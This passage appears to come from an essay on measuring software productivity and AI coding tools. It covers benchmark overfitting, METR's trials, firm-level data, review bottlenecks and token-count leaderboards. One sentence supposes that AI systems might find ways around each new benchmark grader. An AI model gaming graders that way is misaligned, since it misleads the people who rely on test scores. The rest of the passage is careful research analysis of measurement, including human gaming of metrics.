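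The two sides disagreed less than the tone of the exchange suggested. Beck and Orosz also wanted companies to hold engineers accountable, but as teams and for outcomes and impact, while McKinsey wanted to look at individuals and how they spend their time. McKinsey's weakest proposal was to analyze individual contributions. DORA's own rules would exclude this, because DORA measures an application or service and the whole team behind it.

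### Shared tests and progress in machine learning

The view has better evidence in AI, where researchers have competed openly on numbers for decades and others have later checked the results. In *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), the statistician David Donoho credits much of the field's progress to the common task framework, a term he borrows from the linguist Mark Liberman. Under this framework, everyone attempts the same task with the same training data, and a neutral referee scores the entries on test data that the competitors can't see.

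The US defence research agency DARPA adopted this arrangement in the 1980s to revive research on speech recognition and machine translation. A damning report in 1966 had led to deep cuts in translation funding, and sponsors had become wary of impressive demonstrations that led nowhere. A referee's score offered some protection against such demonstrations. In Liberman's account, error rates on such tasks typically fell by a steady percentage each year until they approached a floor set by the task and data quality.

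Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht give shared datasets a similar role in their textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (2022). Donoho's *Data Science at the Singularity* (2024) adds shared code to the explanation. When the data, the code and the scoring rule are all public, a student can download the best method, change one part and find out within days whether the score improved. If it did, everyone else can start from the improved version. Nobody has to agree on why the change works, and an outsider with a good result is hard to ignore.

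The standard example is ImageNet, a collection of photographs that programs must sort into 1,000 categories. In the 2012 competition, a program could make five guesses per photograph, and an error meant all five were wrong. A neural network now known as AlexNet had an error rate of 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. Many computer vision researchers had doubted neural networks, but this result changed their minds quickly because it was clear and came from a test they already accepted.

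This history doesn't isolate the effect of competition. Computers became far faster over the same decades, and no comparable field went without benchmarks. It is easier to check whether the measured progress was real, because someone can write a new test.

### New photographs for an old test

By 2019, researchers had been tuning their models against the same ImageNet test images for years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Rebecca Roelofs, Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues examined how much of the progress was real. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, collecting new photographs from Flickr and asking crowd workers to check the labels, and then ran existing models on 10,000 of the new images.

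Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, a loss equal to about five years of progress, so the published scores were poor forecasts of accuracy on the new test. But the models finished in largely the same order, and each additional point on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. The most recent models lost slightly less than earlier ones, when they should have lost the most if researchers had mainly been fitting the old images. A parallel experiment on CIFAR-10, a test with small pictures in ten categories, found drops of 3 to 15 points and again largely the same order.

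Much of the drop seems to have come from small differences in how the team chose the photographs. When they kept only images on which nearly all the crowd workers agreed, accuracy was slightly higher than on the original test. Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues re-examined the procedure in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) and estimated that, after correcting for errors in measuring this agreement, only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. So scores can depend on details that hardly anyone notices, while the ranking of the models is more stable. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt likewise treats rankings rather than scores as the main product of a benchmark.

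ImageNet is only one test, and its users were mostly academics. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) looks for the same problem among people competing for prizes, using more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle. Kaggle splits its test data into two parts. Competitors can submit repeatedly and see their scores on one part throughout the contest, while the other part decides the winners. Anyone who had merely adapted to the visible part should have scored lower on the hidden one. The researchers found little evidence of substantial overfitting. The clearest exceptions tended to be contests where the test data were scarce or the two parts had not come from the same source.

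### Why reusing a test need not ruin it

Part of the explanation is that luck grows slowly with the number of attempts. Suppose a benchmark has n questions, and k models exist before anyone sees a score. With a probability of at least 95 percent, every model's score will be within this distance of its true accuracy:

√( ln(40k) / 2n )

With 10,000 questions, the margin of error roughly doubles as the number of models grows from one to a million. It is 1.4 percentage points for one model, 2.3 for a thousand, and 3.0 for a million.

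But competitors do see their scores and adjust. *The Ladder* (2015), by Avrim Blum and Hardt, shows how much damage this can do. Suppose a competitor who knows nothing about the subject submits 100 sheets of random guesses on a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The sheets average 50 percent, but some score a little higher by luck and others a little lower. The competitor reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50 percent, then takes the majority answer across all 100 sheets for each question. The sheets now average about 51.3 percent on this test, and the majority answers will score about 60 percent, though the same method will score only 50 percent on new questions.

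Blum and Hardt's remedy is to release less information. Their leaderboard, the Ladder, reports a new best score only if it beats the last reported best by a set margin, and it rounds the score to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best. Here is how a margin of 2 points would work for six submissions by one team:

| Submission | Score on the test | Best on an ordinary leaderboard | Best on the Ladder |
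|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 80 |
| 2 | 81.2 | 81.2 | 80 |
| 3 | 81.7 | 81.7 | 80 |
| 4 | 82.6 | 82.6 | 82 |
| 5 | 83.5 | 83.5 | 82 |
| 6 | 84.8 | 84.8 | 84 |

Suppose the random guesser tries again, starting from a reported best of 50. One sheet will probably pass 52 by luck, and another may pass 54. The competitor learns almost nothing about the other sheets, so there is little to combine. The reported best will usually stop at 52 or 54 instead of reaching 60. Blum and Hardt prove more generally that the possible error in the reported best grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, even if competitors use every report to plan their next attempt. However, the Ladder also hides real improvements smaller than the margin, such as submissions 2 and 3 in the table.

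Kaggle's competitors mostly did fine without the Ladder. One reason may be that they were trying to solve the problem rather than attack the leaderboard. Another comes from *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), in which Horia Mania, John Miller, Schmidt and colleagues found that image models tend to make the same mistakes. Testing a thousand similar models therefore gives far fewer chances of a lucky score than testing a thousand unrelated ones.

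### From photographs to language models

These results carry over only partly to language models. Most of the ImageNet models had trained on the same photographs, and the test photographs were separate. Language-model developers assemble their own training text, much of it from the web, where benchmark questions and answers also circulate. The Ladder doesn't protect against this contamination, because the model has learned from the questions themselves rather than from the reported scores. Any test made from public material has this weakness, including SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software.

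In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI ran a test similar to the ImageNet replication. They wrote about 1,200 new problems to match GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics questions. Some families of models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models barely dropped. Such uneven drops can change the order of models with close scores, whereas in the ImageNet replication all the models lost a similar amount.

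Developers can also raise a score without seeing any test questions, by training on many questions of the same type. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Hardt studied this in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024). Newer models beat older ones trained with similar compute on GSM8K and on the knowledge test MMLU. When the researchers gave all the models the same extra training on these types of questions, the newer models' advantage largely disappeared. The original ranking correctly showed which models scored higher, but much of the difference came from how much they had already trained on the type of question being tested.

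The same finding suggests a fix, which is to give every model the same practice before testing it. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025), Guanhua Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt did this with 61 models for each of 24 benchmarks, and the rankings from different benchmarks then agreed much more closely. This restores something like the old ImageNet conditions, in which everyone prepared from the same material. Outsiders can train models this way if the internals are public, but they often can't do so with the leading commercial models. To test those, they have to write new questions or keep the test private.

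### What the view predicts

If well-built targets work, companies that reward only the number of changes should see that number rise and quality suffer, while companies that reward it only when failures stay low should see much less harm. It would be evidence against this view if teams improved both their change count and their failure rate but users kept reporting as many problems as before.

If this view is right, AI models may score lower on new questions, but their order should mostly stay the same. A model that leads a public benchmark should also tend to lead on tasks that nobody trained it for, including work that people pay for. Large changes in the order would seriously weaken the defence of benchmarks, which depends on rankings being more stable than scores.

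When organisers fix a faulty grader or replace leaked questions, the benchmark should also stay informative long enough to justify the work. If developers exhaust each new test within months, or AI systems find a way around each new grader, better design may be possible in principle but still fail to keep up.

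## The case for measuring delivered results directly

A company that buys an AI coding tool usually wants its customers to get better software sooner. People who favour measuring delivered results think the company should check whether that happens instead of designing better proxies. Merged pull requests, deployment frequency and benchmark scores all come earlier in the process, and an improvement in any of them can fail to reach customers. Beck and Orosz made a similar argument in their response to McKinsey, saying that companies should hold teams accountable for outcomes and impact.

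AI coding tools are the main test of this view. They can produce almost any amount of code, so a rising count of lines or pull requests is weak evidence that anyone finished something useful. Researchers have looked for stronger evidence by running randomised trials, in which chance decides who may use AI, and by using work records to compare what developers and companies finished before and after they adopted it.

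### Timing tasks that developers chose in advance

Earlier field experiments found 14 to 51 percent more output with AI tools, but they measured output in lines of code, commits or pull requests. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) points out that a tool can raise these counts without anyone getting more done, for example by writing wordier code. Laboratory experiments avoid that problem by giving everyone the same task, but the task is often unrealistic. Peng and colleagues found a 56 percent speed-up when they asked developers to write a basic web server, a program that probably appears many times in AI models' training data.

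Becker and colleagues, who ran the METR trial that DORA cited, wanted real tasks and a fixed measure. They recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real bugs and feature requests in all and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. After that, a simulated coin flip decided for each task whether the developer could use AI.

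Because the developers defined each task before the flip, AI could not change what counted as a task. A developer who wrote twice as much code to fix a bug got no credit for the extra lines. Other members of the project usually reviewed the result to their normal standard, which made it hard to save time by doing a poor job. The trial's outcome was the change in the time that a task took:

S = (average time with AI ÷ average time without AI) − 1

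A negative S means that AI saved time. The trial produced an S of +19 percent, so AI slowed the developers down. Here is what that result, and everyone's guesses, would mean for a task that takes an hour without AI:

| | Change in time | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 37 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 37 |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 46 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 48 |
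| Measured | +19% | 71 |

The developers had just done the work when they gave their second estimate, but they were still wrong about whether AI had helped. Any company that evaluates tools by asking its staff could be misled in the same way.

The slowdown itself is a finding about the tools of early 2025. The developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, models that are now several generations old, and fewer than half had used Cursor before. The researchers examined 20 possible explanations, partly by labelling 143 hours of screen recordings. They found evidence for five and against six, and could not reach a clear answer on the other nine. Many of the supported explanations were specific to the setting, so the researchers warned against applying the result to other kinds of work or to later models.

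The trial also counted only the hours of the developer who wrote each change. If AI saves that developer an hour but adds an hour of review, the trial still counts an hour saved.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. They worked on more than 800 tasks under the same coin-flip rule. In February, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the returning developers' time by 18 percent, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more. For the newcomers, it estimated a 4 percent cut, with an interval from 15 percent less time to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero, so the trial can't rule out that AI made no difference, but the returning developers' interval also includes time savings of more than a third.

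METR calls the data an unreliable signal, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from it. Some developers declined to join because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put others off. Of those who joined, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

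Withholding tasks from a trial can hide most of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take 2 hours each by hand and 1.8 hours with AI, and the tenth takes 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. All ten would take 38 hours by hand and 18.2 hours with AI, a saving of 52 percent. If the developer withholds the tenth task, the trial will measure a saving of only 10 percent, even if the coin flip assigning the tasks is fair and everyone reports their hours honestly.

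METR therefore thinks that its estimates probably understate the time saved. Other problems make the figures hard to interpret in either direction. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was busy, so they found it difficult to say how long the agent's task had taken them. Some produced work of a different quality with AI, for instance with more or fewer tests. Others chose different tasks because agents were good at them, and an hour saved on an unimportant task is worth less.

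Because many developers no longer want to work without AI, METR has tried comparing one model with another. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to work with Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both made by Anthropic. Each participant had eight hours of active work to speed up the same script for fine-tuning an AI model (training an existing model further). People with Fable 5 needed roughly 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

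In this design, nobody can withhold a task and nobody has to give up AI. But the result compares only two models on one task, so it doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. The task also probably suits AI well, because a timer can check every attempt. Members of a product team have to agree on what to build and review one another's work, and a faster model may not help much with either.

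### Speed that people feel and value that they create

Surveys are much cheaper than trials, and they yield much larger estimates of the gains from AI. Between February and April, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and founders, how AI had changed their work. The median answer was that AI made them 3 times as fast. When METR asked instead how much more *value* they produced, the median was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording.

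Gains in speed and value can differ even if everyone answers accurately, because AI changes which tasks people take on. Suppose a researcher spends 9 hours on an analysis that AI doesn't help with, and 1 hour having AI build an interactive dashboard that would have taken 21 hours by hand. Without AI, this work would have taken 30 hours rather than 10, so the researcher is 3 times as fast. But nobody would have spent 21 hours on the dashboard. If the dashboard is worth the same as 2 hours of analysis, the researcher has produced 11 hours' worth of value in 10 hours, a gain of 10 percent.

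People also misjudge their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. Seven respondents put their gain at tenfold or more on at least two questions. METR could check public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. The median respondent recalled a gain in value of 1.3 times for March 2025, when the earlier trial was measuring a slowdown, although that trial involved different people and measured time rather than value.

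Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied to its survey, and those who did may be unusually interested in AI. The size of the gap between felt and measured gains is also uncertain for current tools, because METR knows of only one study, its own 2025 trial, that collected both for the same people and the same outcome. A company could reasonably use a survey to find out where engineers think AI helps, but not to decide how many engineers it needs.

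### Finished work at 700 companies

Trials measure how long individual tasks take, but a company cares about what all its engineers finish together. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied this with records from Jellyfish, a platform that companies use to analyse their engineering teams. The August version covers 300 million work events at 718 companies from January 2021 to March 2026. The records follow work from the code engineers write to the issues they resolve, which are entries in a company's task list, such as bugs or features. Engineers resolve an issue once the work is running in the live product.

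Nobody assigned AI to these companies at random, so Chen and Stratton used a difference-in-differences design, comparing early adopters with companies that adopted later or not at all. Suppose one company adopts coding agents in March and a similar company adopts them in September. From February to June, weekly pull requests rise from 100 to 130 at the early adopter and from 100 to 107 at the other company. Changes that affect both companies, such as the season or the economy, probably account for 7 of the early adopter's 30 additional pull requests, which leaves 23 for the agents.

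Chen and Stratton estimated separate effects for AI assistants, which suggest code, and for agents, which carry out longer tasks semi-independently:

| Measure | Assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12%, not significant | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5%, not significant | +23% |
| Issues resolved | Small rise, not significant | Small rise, not significant |
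| Whole projects or features completed | Small rise, not significant | Small rise, not significant |

For agents, the estimates rule out a rise in finished work of more than 12 percent. A gain of 8 percent would still fit the data, and at a company with 500 engineers that would be like hiring another 40. But a manager who used the pull request count to measure output would have overstated the gain by a factor of at least about two.

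Engineers with agents might take on bigger issues, so the same number of issues could contain more work. To check this, Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need to resolve each issue. The average predicted time didn't change after companies adopted AI. This is good evidence that issues didn't get bigger, but it can't show whether the finished work was better or more useful to customers.

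Another possibility is that companies used the gain to cut costs by finishing the same work with fewer people. Chen and Stratton found no significant effect on employment. For agents, they could rule out a fall of more than 2.9 percent in a company's total staff, but their estimate for engineers was less precise and ruled out only a fall of more than 13.8 percent. They therefore could not rule out that companies had cut their engineers by 10 percent and kept output steady, which would mean each remaining engineer was producing 11 percent more.

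The comparison is valid only if early and late adopters would otherwise have followed similar paths. Chen and Stratton defend this assumption by noting that legal approval, security checks and small pilots take much longer at some companies than at others, for reasons that probably have little to do with growth. A company that buys agents as part of a wider reorganisation would still be a problem, because the reorganisation itself could affect the results. The estimates also average over everyone at a company, including engineers who never used the tool, so the effect on actual users may be larger. But this dilutes the estimates for code and issues alike, so it doesn't explain why code rose more.

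Chen and Stratton updated the paper on November 14. According to Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026), the new version covers 445 million events from 655 companies through August 2026. Woodruff had argued that week that companies produce code faster than developers can read it, and he thinks the revised paper supports this argument.

### The queue for review

Chen and Stratton trace the missing output to code review. After companies adopted agents, reviews took longer and contained more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

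Suppose a team submits 20 pull requests a week, and its reviewers have time for 22. Agents raise submissions by 23 percent, to about 25. The reviewers can still handle only 22, so finished work rises by 10 percent and the queue grows by about 3 a week. If each change also takes 10 percent longer to review, because there is more to correct, the reviewers can handle only 20 a week, and the team finishes as much as before while submitting 23 percent more.

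Reviewers have some reason to be slow. Project maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing changes that recent AI agents wrote for a well-known benchmark, according to *Notas de investigación*, the Spanish edition of METR's research notes.

Other companies have reported similar queues. An article from the publisher O'Reilly describes data from CircleCI, which sells automated testing, on 28 million workflows (automated runs that build and test code). Activity was heavy on feature branches, the separate copies where engineers develop changes, but throughput was flat or falling on the main branch, where teams combine finished changes. CircleCI benefits if customers think testing is the problem, but Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, has no such interest and described much the same thing in a June 2026 talk. She said that writing code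 rarely slows her team down anymore, but verification, review and security do.

METR's early trials randomised individual tasks and timed the developers who wrote the code. This design would largely miss the delay from the bottleneck, because a shared queue slows tasks done with AI and without it alike.

### Larger gains on GitHub

Some studies have found larger effects than Chen and Stratton did. *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compared a coding agent with a copilot, a tool that suggests code, among regular copilot users. The agent reduced the effort tasks required and completed some that participants might not have managed. A trial that only times tasks doesn't measure this second benefit, because a task that a person can't finish has no time to compare.

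The largest study of individual developers is *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, by Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026). They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, using public activity and Microsoft's internal records of who used which AI tool. They matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. Current non-adopters would have been a less reliable comparison, because many of them may use AI privately.

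Their estimates combine the effects of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. Each figure is a multiple of what the developers would have produced without AI.

| Stage | Output with AI (without AI = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
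| Releases | 1.3 |

Counting lines of code would show a seventeenfold gain, while counting releases would show a gain of 30 percent. The release figure leaves out agents that work alone. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* explains that the researchers did not estimate the effect of these agents because they cannot release software directly.

Even 30 percent is well above the 12 percent limit that Chen and Stratton found for finished issues. The studies cover different people, since many GitHub developers work on small projects where nobody has to wait for a reviewer. They also count releases in one case and finished issues in the other. A release is a packaged version of a program, and a developer can publish three small ones instead of one large one. Demirer and colleagues measured people who had started using a tool themselves, while Chen and Stratton measured whole companies, including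 people who ignored it.

Developers might also adopt AI just as they start an ambitious project, which would make the tool look better than it is. Demirer and colleagues guarded against this by matching on the previous 12 weeks of activity and by running the same analysis on coding tools without AI. If developers tended to adopt any new tool at the start of a burst of work, the tools without AI should have shown a burst too. The results held up, but the study is still weaker evidence of cause than a randomised trial.

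The researchers then looked for the extra software in four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's store and hardly at all on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four, and a larger share of them failed to reach even a modest audience. The added apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them; the data don't show which. The marketplaces also don't cover software that companies write for their own use, where a program with 20 users may be very valuable.

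### What happens to the hours that AI saves

These studies measure the gains so far. The size of future gains depends on whether people can use the time they save on coding to relieve the bottleneck.

Demirer and colleagues model software as a series of stages, each of which combines the output of the previous stage with new effort, such as review. If the output of one stage grows by a factor A and nothing else changes, the next stage grows by

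[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

Here θ is the weight of the earlier stage's output. The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily more code can make up for a shortage of review. Extra code can do so fairly easily if σ is above 1, but is nearly useless without extra review if σ is close to zero. Demirer and colleagues estimate that σ is 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3.

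This formula holds the hours spent on review fixed. METR (2026) uses a related model of a researcher who can move time from coding to other work. If coding took a share β of the researcher's time before AI and is now g times as fast, total output grows by

U = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1 / (σ − 1))

With the same numbers in both formulas, the difference is large. Suppose coding and review each take half the time, so that θ and β are both 0.5, and σ is 0.25:

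| Coding speed | Total output if review hours stay fixed | Total output if people move to review |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.21 | 1.35 |
| 10 times | 1.26 | 2.03 |
| Unlimited | 1.26 | 2.52 |

If review hours stay fixed, nearly all the benefit comes from the first doubling of coding speed, but if people move to review, a tenfold speed-up doubles output. Chen and Stratton's results look more like the middle column, perhaps because companies had used agents for only a short time and had not yet reorganised. Eastwood reports that Demirer advises making teams smaller and moving people to the later stages. Moving people may be harder than the right-hand column assumes, because an engineer who is good at writing code may know too little about a colleague's part of the product to review it well. AI may also take over more of the reviewing, which would raise the figures in both columns.

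The same kind of model can turn a count of code into an estimate of value. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge 8 times as much code per day as they did before AI. METR's Thomas Kwa argued in July 2026 that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase implies that coding agents alone more than double what an individual researcher there achieves. Kwa correctly allows for bottlenecks but starts from an activity metric. If much of the extra code is padding, or if agents write three lines where a person would write one, the true gain is smaller. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) could draw on internal evidence instead, but Anthropic redacted most of it.

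### Slow, costly and still a proxy

The cost of a more precise trial can be roughly estimated from the 2025 trial. Its confidence interval ran from 2 to 39 percent, or about 18.5 points on either side of the middle. Because an interval narrows with the square root of the number of tasks, reaching 5 points on either side would take almost 14 times as many tasks, or about 3,400. At 2 hours a task and $150 an hour, the developers alone would cost about $1 million. METR expects such trials to become more expensive because the tasks people would now give to AI take increasingly long to do by hand.

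By the time studies of delivered results are published, developers have moved on to newer tools. The second METR trial started in August 2025 and reported six months later, and Chen and Stratton's August 2026 paper used records that ended in March. A manager choosing a tool this month must rely on a faster measure, usually a proxy.

Resolved issues are also a proxy, and engineers can split them as easily as pull requests. Companies use Jellyfish to monitor such counts, so some may already have been rewarding them during the study. Releases and downloads have similar weaknesses. Profit is closer to what the company wants, but it depends on the sales team, competitors and the economy as well as the software.

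Anyone who judges a single team by its results therefore faces a trade-off, because a measure closer to delivered value often contains more luck. For a team of eight engineers, quarterly revenue could easily be as noisy as the measure in the earlier case, where only a quarter of a high score was true value. A less direct but less noisy measure, such as the number of serious bugs that customers report, might identify the better team more reliably. Luck largely cancels out when results are averaged over hundreds of companies, so delivered results are a better guide to whether a kind of tool works than to which engineer deserves a bonus.

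### A trial of whole teams

To settle the size of the gain, a study would have to randomise teams rather than tasks, because team members share a review queue. One very large company or several smaller ones could run it when they already planned to introduce a new generation of agents. They would randomly assign some teams to get the new agents first and others to keep their current tools for another year. Nobody would have to work without AI, and teams could not withhold the tasks where it helped most. Companies now have to decide whether to replace their old agents with new ones, and the study would measure the gain from doing so.

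The study should also give extra reviewing time to a random half of the teams in each group, to test whether review is limiting the gains.

The researchers would choose which outcomes to measure before the study starts. They could count the features that customers still use six months after release and the defects that customers report, then divide each count by the total hours worked by everyone involved, including reviewers. Because features differ in importance, people who didn't know which teams had the new agents could rate each feature's value. Nobody's pay should depend on any of these numbers.

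Such a trial would need about 280 teams to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a 10 percent gain from the new agents, if a team's yearly output typically varies by 30 percent for unrelated reasons. If output rose mainly in the teams with extra reviewing time, Chen and Stratton's explanation would be right, and companies could get much more from agents by reorganising. If it rose by 30 percent or more with or without the extra time, counts of resolved issues would have left out much of the value that AI adds. If it hardly rose in either group, the obstacle would be something else, perhaps deciding what is worth building.

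## Whether activity targets change the work or only the count

When a company rewards an activity metric, engineers may pad the number and otherwise work as before, which misleads managers but does the software little harm. The target can also change the work. It makes the work worse if it draws effort away from uncounted tasks, but it can help if it gets people to try a useful tool they had been avoiding. Lines of code are the oldest test case, and in 2026 several large companies created another by ranking employees by how many AI tokens they used.

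### Lines of code

Counting lines helps managers estimate what a project will cost. Coding Horror's *Diseconomies of Scale and Lines of Code* quotes the software engineering writer Steve McConnell, who calls size "easily the most significant determinant" of a project's effort, cost and schedule. At industry averages, a 10,000-line program takes 13.5 staff-months, or about 740 lines per person per month. A 100,000-line program takes 170 staff-months, or about 590 lines per person per month. A manager who scored engineers by lines would therefore score those on the large program about a fifth lower, whatever the quality of their work.

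The number of lines of code also depends on the programming language. Kansas State University's *Software Project Management* teaches that counting lines may make sense for COBOL and FORTRAN, two early languages, but that modern languages and ready-made libraries make programs much shorter.

Even within one language, counting lines rewards verbose code. Suppose an online shop wants to cut twelve prices by 5 percent. An engineer can write a three-line loop or copy the same statement twelve times. The copies score four times as much. If the discount later changes, an engineer will have to edit all twelve lines, and those edits may count too.

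The best-known protest against the metric, Bill Atkinson's report of −2000 lines at Apple, comes from one colleague's recollection. Andy Hertzfeld, who programmed much of the original Macintosh, published the story about 22 years later on Folklore, a website of first-hand memories that was new when Gruber (2004) recommended it.

MacTrast's *Amazing Apple Anecdote* (2012) reproduces Hertzfeld's account. In early 1982, managers of Apple's Lisa computer project asked each engineer to fill in a form every Friday reporting how many lines of code they had written. Atkinson, one of the engineers, had made some graphics operations almost six times faster by rewriting code, and he protested the first time he had to fill in the form. Hertzfeld was not sure how the managers reacted, but a couple of weeks later they stopped asking Atkinson for the form.

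Atkinson ignored the incentive in Hertzfeld's story, though people often tell it as a story about bad incentives. It doesn't show whether the form led other Lisa engineers to write longer code.

### The removal of GitHub's streak counter

Better evidence about behaviour comes from GitHub, the website where many developers store and share code. Each profile showed how many days in a row its owner had contributed, and the owner's longest streak, until GitHub removed both counters without warning on 19 May 2016. *How Gamification Affects Software Developers* (Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs, 2020) used the removal as a natural experiment, because developers could not have adjusted to it in advance.

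The researchers reconstructed the streaks of 433,138 developers from more than 290 million contributions. They included only people with at least 100 commits and a known location, which they needed to work out when each person's day ended.

| Behaviour | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of streaks over 14 days | 26 days | 22 days |
| Streaks of at least 14 days that passed 100 days | 4.4% | 2.0% |
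| Days with only one contribution, in streaks of 60 days or more | 36% | 32% |
| Share of contributions made on weekends, all developers | 21.9% | 21.8% |
| Share made on weekends, developers with a streak of 20 days or more | 24.3% | 24.0% |

Days with only one contribution are the most telling, because a developer may make one small change late in the evening just to save the streak. Such days made up more than 40 percent of the last part of long streaks before the streak counter was removed, and about 36 percent afterwards. Some of this fall may come from a change in who had long streaks, since people who keep one up without a counter probably work every day anyway.

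The weekend result is weaker. Moldon and colleagues estimated that the weekend share fell by 3.7 percentage points when they compared two weeks on either side of the removal, by 2.4 points with three weeks on either side, and by only 0.1 points over a full year. A US public holiday on 30 May may have affected the short comparisons. The researchers repeated the test with false removal dates, and no earlier week in 2016 showed as large a drop, but some weeks that autumn came close.

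Developers may also have copied one another. After the removal, the correlation between the long streaks of developers who followed each other fell by about half, but the correlation for eight-day streaks did not fall.

About 1,600 of the developers had copied a template for a challenge to code for 100 days in a row. Some gave up when the counter disappeared, but others still reached 100 days. Many of those who did stopped before day 105. A target can evidently get people to practise, but many will stop soon after they reach it.

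The streak counter therefore changed when some people worked and how they spread their work over the week. GitHub paid nothing for a streak, though a long one may have had some career value because employers look at GitHub profiles. The changes were mostly modest, and the study didn't measure code quality.

### Token leaderboards at Meta and Amazon

Token counts appealed to managers for much the same reasons as earlier counts. LeadDev notes that they are automatic, work across thousands of engineers and can be shown to executives on a dashboard. Employees were soon using the word "tokenmaxxing" for driving up their own token use to look good.

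In 2025, Meta's head of people told employees that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026, and eWeek's *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews* reported that AI use now influenced promotions and bonuses. An employee then built a leaderboard called Claudeonomics, after Anthropic's Claude models. According to *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026), it tracked more than 85,000 employees, listed the top 250 and awarded titles such as "Token Legend".

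Meta employees used about 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or roughly 700 million each. The heaviest user consumed 281 billion, about 400 times the average. At $5 per million tokens, that would have cost more than $1.4 million. In *The Pulse*, Gergely Orosz (2026) calculated that the whole company's use would have cost $900 million at Anthropic's public prices, but he thought Meta probably paid much less. The total on Meta's token leaderboard reached 73.7 trillion before the leaderboard closed, according to a report by The Information quoted in Parekh's *AI: Meta steps back from AI 'tokenmaxxing'*.

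The leaderboard closed in April, two days after The Information revealed it. According to a notice on the page, it closed because its data had been shared outside the company. Meta told Munis that the employee had taken it down without a request from Meta.

The value of the work done with those tokens is much less certain. Engineers at Meta told Orosz that the people at the top of the leaderboard were producing throwaway work, and that colleagues could see this in the logs of their AI prompts. One engineer also blamed some outages on careless AI-written code. This is one anonymous person's impression, but if it is right, the push for AI use harmed the product as well as wasting money.

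Amazon set a target for more than 80 percent of developers to use AI each week, according to employees interviewed for the May Financial Times article *Amazon staff use AI tool for unnecessary tasks to inflate usage scores*. The company also started tracking tokens on internal leaderboards. Some employees said colleagues were using MeshClaw, an in-house tool for running AI agents, on unnecessary tasks to raise their token counts. Amazon had told staff that token statistics would not affect their performance evaluations, but several believed managers were watching the statistics anyway. Austin predicted that employees would have this fear when a company promises to use a measurement only for information.

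Amazon closed one leaderboard, KiroRank, on 29 May. heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?* reports that senior vice president Dave Treadwell told employees, "Please don’t use AI just for the sake of using AI." Amazon called the board an unapproved trial version made by a group of employees. Its internal announcement said the board was closing because it had achieved its goal of encouraging AI use. Several employees told 404 Media they suspected the real reasons were cheating and cost. Some admitted to cheating themselves, one of them after managers complained that the employee wasn't using AI enough.

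### Dashboards at Microsoft and minimum spending at Salesforce

Orosz is also the main source for Microsoft and Salesforce. He reports that Microsoft has had an internal token leaderboard since January 2026, and that some very senior engineers and vice presidents rank near the top although they write little code. A fairly new engineer there told him that dashboards also track the share of code written by AI. The engineer worried about seeming to use AI too little, so they had it build features nobody wanted, gave it tasks that would have been faster to do by hand, and asked it questions that the documentation already answered. Asking the AI took ten times as long as looking up the answer.

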